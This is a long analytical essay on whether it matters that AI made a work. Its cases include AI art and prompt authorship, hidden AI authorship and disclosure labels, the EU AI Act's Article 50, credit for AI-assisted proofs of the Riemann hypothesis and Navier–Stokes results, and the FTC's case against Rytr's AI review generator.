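In *Synthetic Disenchantment*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Julia Minarik extends Danto's thought experiment about a gallery of red canvases. She imagines two red canvases side by side that look identical. When the curator explains that a person made the left one and an image generator made the right one, her regard for the right one collapses.

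Someone who thinks this is mere bias can repeat Koestler's complaint, since nothing on either canvas has changed. The picture test strengthens the charge, because people who say they loathe AI art admired it when nobody told them what it was. Similarly, if an employer ranked otherwise identical job applications by the applicants' names, people would not accept the excuse that the names changed how the applications read.

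Minarik accepts that the preference is centred on humans but denies that it is misguided. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. To call a work creative is to praise something its maker did.
2. What the maker did is part of the work's history, so two works that look the same can differ in creativity.
3. The thing people praise is a certain kind of choice. The maker tries something unknown, without following instructions or acting at random, because of some insight that it will be worth the trouble.
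4. The choices of present-day AI are worth less to people than those of a human artist.
5. So people have good reason to value the human canvas more.

The first two steps are close to Dutton's view of art as achievement. They also answer the simplest version of the bias charge, because a visitor who learns how a painting was made learns something relevant to whether it is creative.

The argument depends almost entirely on the fourth step, for which Minarik gives two reasons. One is that people can learn less from what a machine does. A typical image generator starts with random noise and removes it bit by bit until a picture remains. Nobody can imagine doing that themselves, or try it. But anyone who has used a Polaroid camera can work out how another photographer got a certain blue-green tint, and perhaps use the technique.

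This is the weaker reason, since Minarik grants that the value might be there even if people can't reach it. People can also learn from a machine's results without sharing its method. Chess players, for example, study moves that no human would have found, and then play them. The essay also describes the generator as stuck in one narrow activity, unable to cut up its own picture and paste it onto paper, but that is harder to say of systems that write, draw and program.

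The other reason is that making things is a project people share. An artist finds something worth looking at and shows it to other people, and part of everyone's pleasure comes from enjoying it together. A machine that takes no pleasure in what it finds can't share in this. This reason does explain why the curator's remark matters, and why it would still matter however good the pictures became. It assumes that AI feels nothing about what it makes, and Minarik allows that people might one day treat AIs as members of the community and value their creativity too.

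Only some people have this reason to care, also. A commuter who reads a horror novel to be frightened may not want the author's company, and isn't wrong not to care who wrote it.

Even if Minarik is right, the preference can affect judgements it doesn't justify. A visitor may reasonably find the AI canvas less creative, value it less or not want it on the wall, but would be wrong to say that its red is less intense. Readers who enjoyed a poem would likewise be wrong to decide that it scans badly once they learn that a machine wrote it. Ratings in label experiments probably mix justified and unjustified judgements, and an overall score like the 0.81 points can't separate them.

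### What a person who writes prompts achieves

The two canvases have one maker each, but in practice a person is nearly always involved in AI art, and it is hard to say what that person did. In August 2022 Jason Allen won $300 and first prize in the amateur digital art class at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with the generator Midjourney. Many people called his entry deceptive. Cross, in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant*, is less sure. Allen had signed the work "Jason M Allen via Midjourney", and he broke no rule. The judges didn't know he had used AI, but said afterwards they would have given him the prize anyway.

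The signature corrected the false impression only for viewers who knew what Midjourney was. A judge who didn't might have taken it for the name of a printing firm. Similarly, the small print on Vanderbilt's email helped only students who read to the bottom. The signature is still good evidence that Allen was not trying to hide anything.

Cross gives two answers to Dutton's question of what the artist has achieved. In the first, which he calls the production paradigm, the goal is to make a good picture, and the AI is a tool like a camera or a collaborator like a studio assistant. Allen spent hours refining his prompt, chose among the results and edited the winner in Photoshop. But he had less control than a photographer, who can know in advance what a filter will do, because nobody can know exactly which picture a prompt will produce.

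In 2023 the US Copyright Office refused to register the picture because Allen's "sole contribution" to the part Midjourney generated was the text prompt. Misselhorn likewise compares prompting with commissioning a picture. The comparison seems about right for most prompts. A patron who sends back two hundred drafts has done more than one who accepts the first, and may deserve some credit for taste and patience, but not for the brushwork.

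Misselhorn also argues that a purely AI-made picture is not art at all, because a work of art needs an author who can take responsibility for it, and an AI can't. Misselhorn and Cross both discuss Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a factory-made urinal that he signed and sent to an exhibition in 1917. Misselhorn takes it to show that looking like art doesn't make something art, so an AI image may look like art and still be a fake. Cross instead concludes that if a signed urinal is art, Allen's picture should easily qualify. Duchamp took responsibility for a urinal he did not make, and it is hard to see why a person who selects and signs an AI image couldn't take responsibility for it in the same way.

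In Cross's other answer, the exploration paradigm, the artist investigates the AI. For *Critically Extant* (2022), Sofia Crespo asked a generator for pictures of endangered species. Its Taurus gudgeon, a small freshwater fish from Turkey, doesn't look like a fish, because there are hardly any pictures of the real one online. The images show what Crespo learned about the generator, and through it about what people bother to photograph. An artist working like this has no motive to hide the AI, because the pictures would just be bad drawings if she passed them off as her own.

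False authorship is therefore a temptation mainly for people who work the way Allen did, whose viewers admire the finished picture and credit its skill to the person named. The same is true of novelists, whose readers usually admire the sentences and assume that the person named on the cover wrote them.

### Hidden AI and hidden ghostwriters

Celebrities have put their names on other people's novels for years, and the law has never required them to disclose this. In *Regulating Hidden AI Authorship*, the legal scholar Jacob Noti-Victor argues that hidden AI is different. The article begins with the Marvel series *Secret Invasion*, whose opening credits drew little attention from viewers in June 2023 until the director mentioned that AI had generated the images. After an outcry, Marvel said that AI was only one of the tools its artists used.

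Producers who watched that happen had a reason to hide their use of AI, and copyright gives them another. American copyright law protects only what humans create, so a studio that admits to using AI for the main part of a work may be unable to stop others from copying it for free. A producer who conceals the AI keeps both the audience's goodwill and the exclusive right to sell the work.

Noti-Victor then gives three reasons why buyers may care. Some object to AI on ethical grounds, because it takes artists' jobs. Others want the authenticity they find in human work. Fans also feel attached to a particular artist, and an AI imitation of that artist's voice exploits the attachment. Because the law does not have to protect every preference, the article also argues that people use art to meet another mind, and in doing so work out who they are, learn to feel for others and take part in politics.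 This requires at least that the writer and reader both be human. A reader who doesn't know whether a human wrote a book can't engage with it in this way, and is left with a product that may or may not entertain them.

This explains how ghostwriting differs. A reader moved by a ghostwritten memoir has still encountered a human mind, even if that person's name is not on the cover. A fully AI-written novel may have had no mind behind it.

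Noti-Victor's argument works for readers who want contact with any human author, but much less well for those who want contact with the person named. In *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane falls in love with the mind in Christian's letters, and it doesn't help her that Cyrano, who wrote them, is also human. If contact between minds is what matters in art, some hidden ghostwriting looks worse than its legal treatment suggests, and the argument gives a reason to be stricter about both hidden ghostwriting and hidden AI authorship.

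Convention may explain the difference better. Most people know that a footballer's autobiography has a ghostwriter. They don't expect one for a debut horror novel, where the writing is most of what the author has to offer. An undisclosed human ghostwriter would mislead the novel's readers about the author's talent just as an AI would. As with Ruth's letters, using AI would no longer mislead readers if they came to expect it.

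AI can also produce falsely credited work on a larger scale than ghostwriters, who are slow and have to be paid. The music streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent. Much of this music therefore exists to collect royalties, and its makers may not mind if no human hears it. Deezer labels the tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations, which must also keep the audience small. The upload figures therefore greatly overstate how many listeners the tracks deceive, but they show how cheap it has become to try.

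### Three problems with labels

Disclosure is the obvious remedy if hidden AI authorship wrongs people, but few works fit a label of simply "AI" or "human". Ballard says she wrote a novel and someone else's software then changed it. Allen wrote prompts, then used Photoshop. Hachette, which withdrew *Shy Girl* citing "original creative expression", tells its authors that it uses AI for "operational" tasks and not "creative" ones, according to Publishers Weekly. It counts short marketing texts as operational and admits that the distinction can be difficult.

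A percentage is no better, since a detector's score of 78 per cent doesn't show who thought of the plot. Noti-Victor would require disclosure only when AI contributes to the creative heart of a work, so a novelist who uses it to check spelling need say nothing. That settles the easy cases, but the creative heart varies between works. It may be the plot in a thriller, but in a prose poem it is the wording. A statement of who did what would be more informative, for example that the author devised the story and a model drafted the chapters. Most readers would understand that at once, and it would fit on a copyright page.

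The second problem is that labels punish people for honesty. Suppose a novel written with AI would earn $100,000 without a label and $80,000 with one. If the author hides the AI, there is a chance *p* that someone exposes it, in which case the book earns nothing and costs the author a further amount *F* in penalties and refunds. In thousands of dollars, silence pays when

100(1 − p) − pF > 80, that is, when p < 20 / (100 + F).

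With no penalty, the author does better by keeping quiet as long as the risk of exposure is below 20 per cent. A penalty *F* of $100,000 lowers that threshold to 10 per cent, and a penalty of $300,000 lowers it to 5 per cent. A voluntary label will mostly attract authors who are unusually scrupulous or expect to be caught. It may even help authors who don't use it, because once some AI books carry a label, readers will more readily assume that a human wrote the rest.

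Labeling work as AI-made reduces sales because buyers care about its origin, which is a poor reason to hide that origin from them. But because sellers lose sales by disclosing, disclosure has to be enforced. Noti-Victor proposes using existing law to raise *F*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency that also polices fake reviews, could act against sellers who mislead buyers about a work's origin. Courts could also use a neglected doctrine called copyright misuse. An owner who claims copyright in public-domain material, such as purely AI-generated text, would lose the power to enforce copyright even in the parts that a human wrote. A studio could lose far more money that way than from a fine.

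Heavier penalties make the third problem worse, because some of the people accused will be innocent. Noorda asks how authors who haven't used AI are supposed to prove "the 'humanness' of their writing". In the picture test, people attributed human-made pictures to AI 37 per cent of the time, so suspicious readers are bound to accuse some human authors. Detectors are far more accurate, but even with a low error rate they wrongly flag some honest novelists, as they do some honest students.

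An accused author can look for evidence outside the text. In November 2026 another novelist, whose agent had reportedly dropped her book, denied using AI and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research as evidence (The Bookseller, *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*). The report doesn't settle whether she used it. Such records are good evidence because a year of revisions would take a lot of work to fake, but a writer who works on a screen and saves over each old version may have none to show. It would be fairer for publishers to ask about AI when they buy a book, and to agree then on what records the author should keep, than to demand proof after an accusation has spread online.

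### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, the best-known law on labelling AI content, places different duties on companies that supply AI and on those who use it professionally. Suppliers must ensure that their systems mark generated audio, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Tools that only help with ordinary editing or don't substantially change what the user put in are exempt.

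A professional user must disclose the use of AI to the public in two situations. The first is a deepfake, which the Act defines as an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places, things or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an obviously artistic, satirical or fictional work, the user need only disclose that it exists, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A line in the credits would presumably be enough. The second is text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. Disclosure is also not required for uses that the law authorises for dealing with crime.

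The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark, but it proposed no such delay for people who publish deepfakes or text.

Even if an AI had written every word of *Shy Girl*, Article 50 would not have required a notice on the cover, because a horror novel does not inform the public about matters of public interest, and Hachette had editorial responsibility for it in any case. The supplier's hidden mark would have offered readers little protection either, since retyping a page removes anything stored alongside the text. An AI song that imitates a living singer may well count as a deepfake, but a song in an invented voice does not resemble anybody, and a picture of an imaginary landscape does not show a real place. The deepfake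 rule covers works that mislead people about what happened in the world. A buyer misled only about who wrote a novel must rely on ordinary consumer law or the publisher's honesty.

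## A computer-checked proof: where origin matters least

The name attached to a recording or poem changed how critics and readers judged it, but a name makes no difference to whether a mathematical proof is correct. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, places certain zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers on a single line. This limits how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of source code for a proof checker called Lean, but no paper (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

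### What the checker establishes

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from a few basic assumptions and earlier steps. The rules don't depend on who wrote the steps, so a proof that passes is equally good whether a person or an AI found it.

Within hours of the announcement, Sutherland reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that independently written checkers accepted the proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Code can prove something other than what its title suggests, so they used two separate tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. A checker can also have a bug, so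 they ran several, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

The first worry, a practical one, is that a reader who takes "comes with Lean code" to mean "proved" can end up with a false belief although nobody has lied. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. A passage from the same post, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI did not claim that the code proved more than that.

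### Two identical papers

In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how a journal asked one of them for a brief opinion on a paper by a prominent mathematician. As he read, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. A note at the end disclosed help from AI, so he did not feel deceived. But the note was too vague to show what the author had done, and the paper made him uneasy.

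To explain the unease, Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one written by a person without AI and the other generated entirely by AI. A reader can use the theorems and proofs in either one equally well. They think the papers differ in how each relates to the people who do mathematics. Readers used to presume that whoever wrote out a proof had engaged with the argument and understood it, but they can't presume this of the AI-generated paper.

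The presumption that a human author understands their proof was never completely safe. People can work through calculations with little idea of what they mean, and they can also study an AI's proof until they understand it thoroughly. So a paper's AI origin removes a reason to assume that somebody understood the argument, but it doesn't show that nobody did.

Once the Lean community had certified the Riemann proof, mathematicians could say why they accepted the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument works. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running his own checks and starting a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. The second version, dated two days after the announcement, is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen hypotheses that he has not yet proved there.

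The mathematician Brian Conrad told The New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagrees and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In Persiflage's view, Conrad is thinking of a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it.

The old expectation that authors understand what they publish guarded against errors and meant that readers could ask somebody to explain the argument. Lean now guards against errors better than any author, but it doesn't explain anything. Conrad therefore has a point about what was missing, although withholding the proof would not have supplied it. Alpöge doesn't seem to have deceived anyone about this either, since he wrote in his note that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

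People can still supply the missing understanding. If someone who had no part in finding the proof comes to understand it next year, readers will have a person to ask. But understanding the proof later doesn't earn anyone credit for finding it, because that credit depends on what happened in 2026.

### Value in the work and credit to its maker

Suppose Alpöge had released the same code and said he had found the proof alone. The Riemann hypothesis would be just as true, and mathematicians could rely on it just as safely, but he would have lied to them and they would believe something false about him.

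A work's value is what people can get from it, whoever made it, as with the jam recipe in Daniel's letter. Credit is what someone deserves for making it. Falsely claiming to have written a checked proof doesn't change the proof's value, but it gives credit to the wrong person. On Tarsney's effect-based definition, the imagined lie would be deceptive about who proved the hypothesis, at least if some available record showed Claude's part. It would not be deceptive about whether the hypothesis is true.

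It is harder to say how much credit Alpöge deserves for the real proof. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge says that he had the two of them combining ideas from a simpler "toy setting" and guided them to the right analogous situation, and that Claude then produced dozens of steps that amazed him. Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done it without him. That may be right, but one success doesn't show what Claude would have managed with a different mathematician, or with none.

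Persiflage compared Alpöge to someone who finds the proof in a library of all possible books, then agreed with a critic that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and admitted not knowing how to judge Alpöge's achievement. The Lean and Mathlib communities congratulated Alpöge without mentioning Claude, while Rubinstein refers to the "Alpöge/Claude proof". Neither choice is likely to mislead many people, since the announcement names Claude. But until mathematicians settle on a convention, a name on a proof will be a poor guide to how much the named person did.

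Prize money also depends on credit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but does not award the prize. Lean has established only that the proof is correct, and the institute says that its rules also rest on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding" and govern how it assigns credit.

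Universities have a similar problem when they hire. Hadari and Koberda cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who points out that institutions have used mathematical writing as a sign of both progress in the subject and the writer's expertise. A checked proof is still progress, but as evidence of its author's ability it has the same weakness as a student essay.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and another of the Clay problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can under a smooth outside force, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and translating it into Lean took another 17 hours.

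Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced related results with Alpöge, including a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out a fluid's internal friction. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role in both projects. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the Navier–Stokes result among theorems with a formal proof. The argument that followed was about how OpenAI came to the result and who deserved credit.

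Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a specific method on a related one. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on their Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he got no answer when he asked again about training. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is "not accusing anyone of anything".

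OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, and that it later realised the rumour was about Alpöge and Buckmaster. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and says that the proofs differ significantly. It recognised the pair's priority on their Euler result and said it did not intend to claim the Clay prize. At first it said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. The next day it told The New York Times that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training.

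Buckmaster and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, also disagree about their private conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* sets out both accounts. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and that Bubeck threatened Buckmaster's career. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of that rewrite. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career and says he withdrew it immediately.

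These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, if Buckmaster meant the paper on OpenAI's proof and Bubeck was denying something about the pair's own papers. Bubeck had also told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says turned out to be untrue. OpenAI says its staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, moved agents over from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. That is a lot of management, but it could have involved very little mathematics. Bubeck says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

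The question about data is still partly open. Buckmaster dates the pair's breakthrough to mid-August, within the two months covered by OpenAI's firmer denial, but they had been using Codex for longer than that. Comparing the proofs might not settle the question. Quanta reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so similar arguments could have come from there. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. A Clay rule that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes would let the institute recognise them in the prize citation or recommend including them in the award.

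TNW points out that no independent process has tested either side's account. It suggests checking which OpenAI products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. Rerunning Lean would not help, because the steps would pass even if somebody had copied them.

### When the check is only partial

Checking can replace trust in an author to the extent that it catches errors. Suppose correct work always passes a check, and incorrect work passes with probability *f*. Once a piece of work has passed,

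odds that it is correct = (odds before the check) ÷ *f*.

Suppose also that readers expect a trusted author to be right 90 per cent of the time and a stranger 50 per cent of the time.

| Share of incorrect work that passes | Chance that the trusted author's work is correct | Chance that the stranger's work is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no check) | 90% | 50% |
| One in ten | 98.9% | 90.9% |
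| One in a million | Over 99.999% | Over 99.999% |

The author's name makes no practical difference with the strictest check, but with the check that misses one error in ten, the stranger's work is still about eight times as likely to be wrong as the trusted author's. Someone who puts the trusted author's name on the stranger's work deceives readers about who made it and also makes them too confident that it is correct.

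Most software is in this middle position. A program that passes its tests may still fail on other inputs, or contain a trap that its author knows the tests won't set off. The volunteers who checked the Riemann proof guarded against such traps by running their checkers on an inert export, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. Who wrote those files doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, but it may well affect whether the files are safe to run. Programmers can also prove that a program meets a written specification, but the specification may leave out something the user cares about.

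A translation is harder to check, because the people who need one usually can't read the original. Suppose Ruth falls ill in Poland and brings home a hospital's instructions about her medicine. An agency has a machine translate them and adds a qualified translator's name. The English may read well even if the machine dropped a "not". If it made no mistakes, the translation is as useful to her as the translator's own would have been, but she still ran a risk she thought a professional had removed. A second translator could compare the two texts, and after that the false name would matter much less.

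Readers can check some statements in a factual report but have to take others on trust. Anyone can look up the date of a vote, but when a reporter writes that a minister hesitated before answering, the only evidence may be that the reporter was in the room. If an AI made up the hesitation and a newspaper printed it under a correspondent's name, the sentence would be no better as evidence than an invented memoir. An AI's summary of published voting records is much closer to the Riemann proof, if it links every figure to its source and readers follow the links.

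## The Rytr case: who deceives when a tool writes the review?

Readers mostly have to take customer reviews on trust. Someone who reads that a shampoo stopped a dog from shedding can't check this without buying the shampoo, so they rely on the reviewer having washed a dog with it. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, of helping its customers produce reviews that weren't based on any such experience. Fifteen months later, the FTC decided that Rytr had broken no law.

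### What a review reports

A review claims something about the product, for example that a shampoo reduces shedding, and also that the reviewer has used the product and seen this happen. Readers believe the first claim because they believe the second, so a review, like a memoir, has origin-dependent value. The FTC's rule against fake reviews reflects this by counting people as consumers only if they have bought or used the product, or had some other experience of it or of the business (Federal Register, 2024).

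Suppose a seller invents a customer who says the shampoo made her dog shed less, and the shampoo really does reduce shedding. The claim about the shampoo is true, but the review is false as a report because nobody had the experience it describes. Like an invented memoir, it is also worthless as evidence, so readers who trust it form a true belief only by luck.

Invented reviews also distort average ratings. If 25 customers give the shampoo an average of three stars and the seller adds fifty invented five-star reviews, the average rises to about 4.3. Sellers have good reason to do this. Consumer Reports (2024), a nonprofit that tests products, cites a survey in which 82 per cent of American adults said they consulted reviews, and a study that linked favourable Yelp reviews with 5 to 9 per cent more revenue for restaurants.

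Who chose the words matters much less. Shoppers want to know what happened to the dog, not how well its owner writes, so Ruth can get help with phrasing without making her review less useful. For the same reason, shoppers would learn little from a label like those European law requires on some AI content. An honest customer who used AI to help with the wording would have to label the review, while a seller who made up a customer without using AI would not.

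### How the feature worked

Rytr offered its subscribers 43 kinds of text, including emails, blog posts, story plots and, from April 2021, a "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the user chose a language, a tone such as "convincing" or "worried" and a level of creativity, then typed a few keywords and asked for up to three versions. A $29 monthly subscription covered unlimited text of every kind.

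One user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and Rytr's software wrote a review in the voice of a thrilled owner whose dog smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of a roofing company and got one in the voice of "a roofer by trade" who had been a client for over two years. The software made up all these details.

The draft might happen to match a real buyer's experience. But if each of the three details about the dog independently has an even chance of being true for a given buyer, all three will be true for only one buyer in eight. The real share is probably higher, because people who like a shampoo tend to like several things about it. Still, buyers who posted such drafts unedited would often post something false.

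The FTC found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in December 2022, an average of nearly one a minute. Another subscriber, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews for a business whose name matched the address.

### The charges

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC accused Rytr of both. The deception charge was that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive shoppers. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces this doctrine to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a clothing company that falsely labelled its products as wool. The company argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothes knew the labels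 were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC has since used the doctrine against suppliers of mislabelled art.

The charge of unfairness did not require Rytr to have deceived anyone. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC argued that fake reviews would take sales from honest businesses and lead shoppers, who could not tell them from real ones, to waste money. It saw no offsetting benefits because it thought the feature had "no or de minimis reasonable, legitimate use", meaning almost none.

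Consumer Reports adds that a real customer would have to delete most of the invented details and add their own to make a draft truthful, so the draft would hardly save any work. Rytr marketed its service to businesses rather than shoppers. It advertised "four easy steps" for producing a review, and editing was not one of them. It also set no limit on how many reviews a subscriber could generate for the same product.

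Consumer Reports compares Rytr with QChex, a company that let users create cheques on any bank account without verifying that they controlled the account. The FTC successfully sued QChex for failing to prevent the obvious fraud. On this view, Rytr is at fault, whether or not anyone there wanted fake reviews, because it built a feature that produced them in ordinary use and did nothing to stop subscribers from generating them in bulk.

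### The dissents

Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted against the complaint. Ferguson objected that the FTC had identified no false statement by Rytr and no posted review that Rytr had generated. He argued that if a product is illegal because somebody could use it to deceive, then pencils, word processors and billboards are illegal too. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell its Betamax video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses, even though people could also use them to copy television programmes illegally.

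Ferguson accepted that a supplier can be liable for a product with both honest and dishonest uses, but only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use it dishonestly. In his example, a case of false authorship, the Waltham Watch Company let another firm use its famous name to sell clocks, and the firm led people to believe Waltham had made them. A court held Waltham responsible because it knew about the deception and did nothing.

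*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) mainly disputes the unfairness charge. Holyoak argues that the FTC treated drafts as if users would post them without reading them. If Rytr had meant users to do that, it would have had little reason to offer them three versions to compare. Even a wrong detail can be useful, because a buyer who reads that the shampoo reduced shedding may remember that their own dog has been shedding more and add this to the review. Shoppers would also benefit from reviews that customers would not have written without help.

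The dissenters could add that a draft has no speaker, so "My pup has been smelling better than ever" is neither true nor false until somebody posts it as their own. Rytr's software showed the sentence only to the subscriber, who already knew whether they had a dog, so Rytr lied to nobody on the standard definition of a lie. The clothing company's labels, by contrast, were already false when the clothes reached the shops.

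That is a good defence against a charge of lying, but a weaker one against a charge of helping others to deceive. Pencils are also a poor comparison, because a pencil adds nothing to what its user writes, whereas Rytr's software supplied the details that would mislead a shopper, such as the dog's shinier coat and the roofer's two years as a client. Nor can Holyoak's account of how people used the drafts explain the heaviest use. Even if the handbag subscriber always asked for three versions and kept one, they would have kept about 13,000 reviews in a month, far more than anyone could honestly write.

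But the FTC's figures don't show that the feature had no honest use. They cover the heaviest users and leave out how many people drafted only one or two reviews. Suppose 10,000 customers had each drafted one honest review. They would outnumber the 24 heaviest subscribers by more than 400 to one but account for less than 4 per cent of the reviews from both groups. So most of the feature's users could have been honest while most of the reviews it produced were fake, and the share of fake reviews matters more to shoppers.

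### The order and its reversal

Rytr, which had already withdrawn the feature, agreed to settle. In December 2024 the FTC voted three to two to approve the final order, which barred the company from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The ban was to last 20 years, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington.

By the end of 2025 Ferguson was chairman. He and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only members left on the five-seat commission, as Broadband Breakfast reported. On 22 December they set the order aside by a vote of 2–0, with Rytr's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists three situations in which courts and the FTC have held suppliers responsible for the means of deception, and argues that Rytr's case matches none of them:

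- A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material. The FTC had alleged only that Rytr's customers might have created such material with its tool.
- The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's was not, because people could use it to write a first draft and then edit it.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the product to break the law. The FTC had shown that some subscribers generated thousands of reviews, but not that Rytr knew, or should have known, that they were using them illegally.

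The two commissioners also rejected the unfairness charge, arguing that the FTC had not shown that injury was likely and had ignored the benefits of a new tool.

The commissioners' answer on marketing material does not address a real disagreement over whether a tool's output counts as its maker's work. Whether the FTC was right to allege in 2024 that Rytr itself "created false and deceptive written content" depends on that question. The commissioners' point about first drafts is plausible, but the passage they cite from the complaint does not mention editing. It mentions only that the software produced detailed reviews quickly and with little effort.

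Their argument about what Rytr knew is stronger. The FTC took its figures from Rytr's own records but did not allege that anyone at the company had looked at them. The claim that Rytr had no reason to know is harder to accept. A subscriber who generates 39,200 reviews of replica handbags and watches in a month is probably not describing personal experience, and anyone who checked the records could have seen that.

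The commissioners also relied on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and consider setting aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Inside Privacy notes that this was the first time the FTC had acted on that instruction. The commissioners reasoned that Rytr had broken no law, so the order protected nobody and any burden it placed on innovation was undue. The plan therefore adds little to the legal argument, because the lack of a violation was already reason enough to lift the ban. If Rytr had broken the law, the commissioners would have needed to weigh the harm from fake reviews against the value of the banned service.

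### Fake reviews are still illegal

All five commissioners, including Ferguson and Holyoak, had voted for the FTC's rule against fake reviews in August 2024. The rule prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), which has the same date as the Rytr decision, was prepared by staff for companies they suspected of breaking the rule and threatens penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If a court counted each review separately, fifty fake reviews could cost a seller more than $2.6 million, though courts can set much lower penalties.

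The FTC's fake review rule covers AI-generated reviews and was still in force in October 2026, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). That month, Newsroom America reported that a federal court had halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation. The FTC accused the company of defrauding people who sought help with sextortion, partly by using deceptive reviews.

FTC staff explain that the rule covers false claims about a reviewer's experience but not about their opinion. Someone who used a shampoo and falsely says they liked it has lied without breaking the rule. Ordinary consumers can't be liable for their reviews anyway, but someone in the business of creating fake reviews can be.

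The rule would probably not have covered Rytr's drafts, because it defines a consumer review as a published one. The FTC kept that condition because an unpublished review "does not in and of itself deceive consumers". But FTC staff also warn businesses not to write a testimonial for someone unless they have good reason to think it matches that person's experience. That advice was meant for advertisers, not companies that make writing tools, but Rytr had no good reason to think the dog's coat had become shinier.

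### When a helper shares the blame

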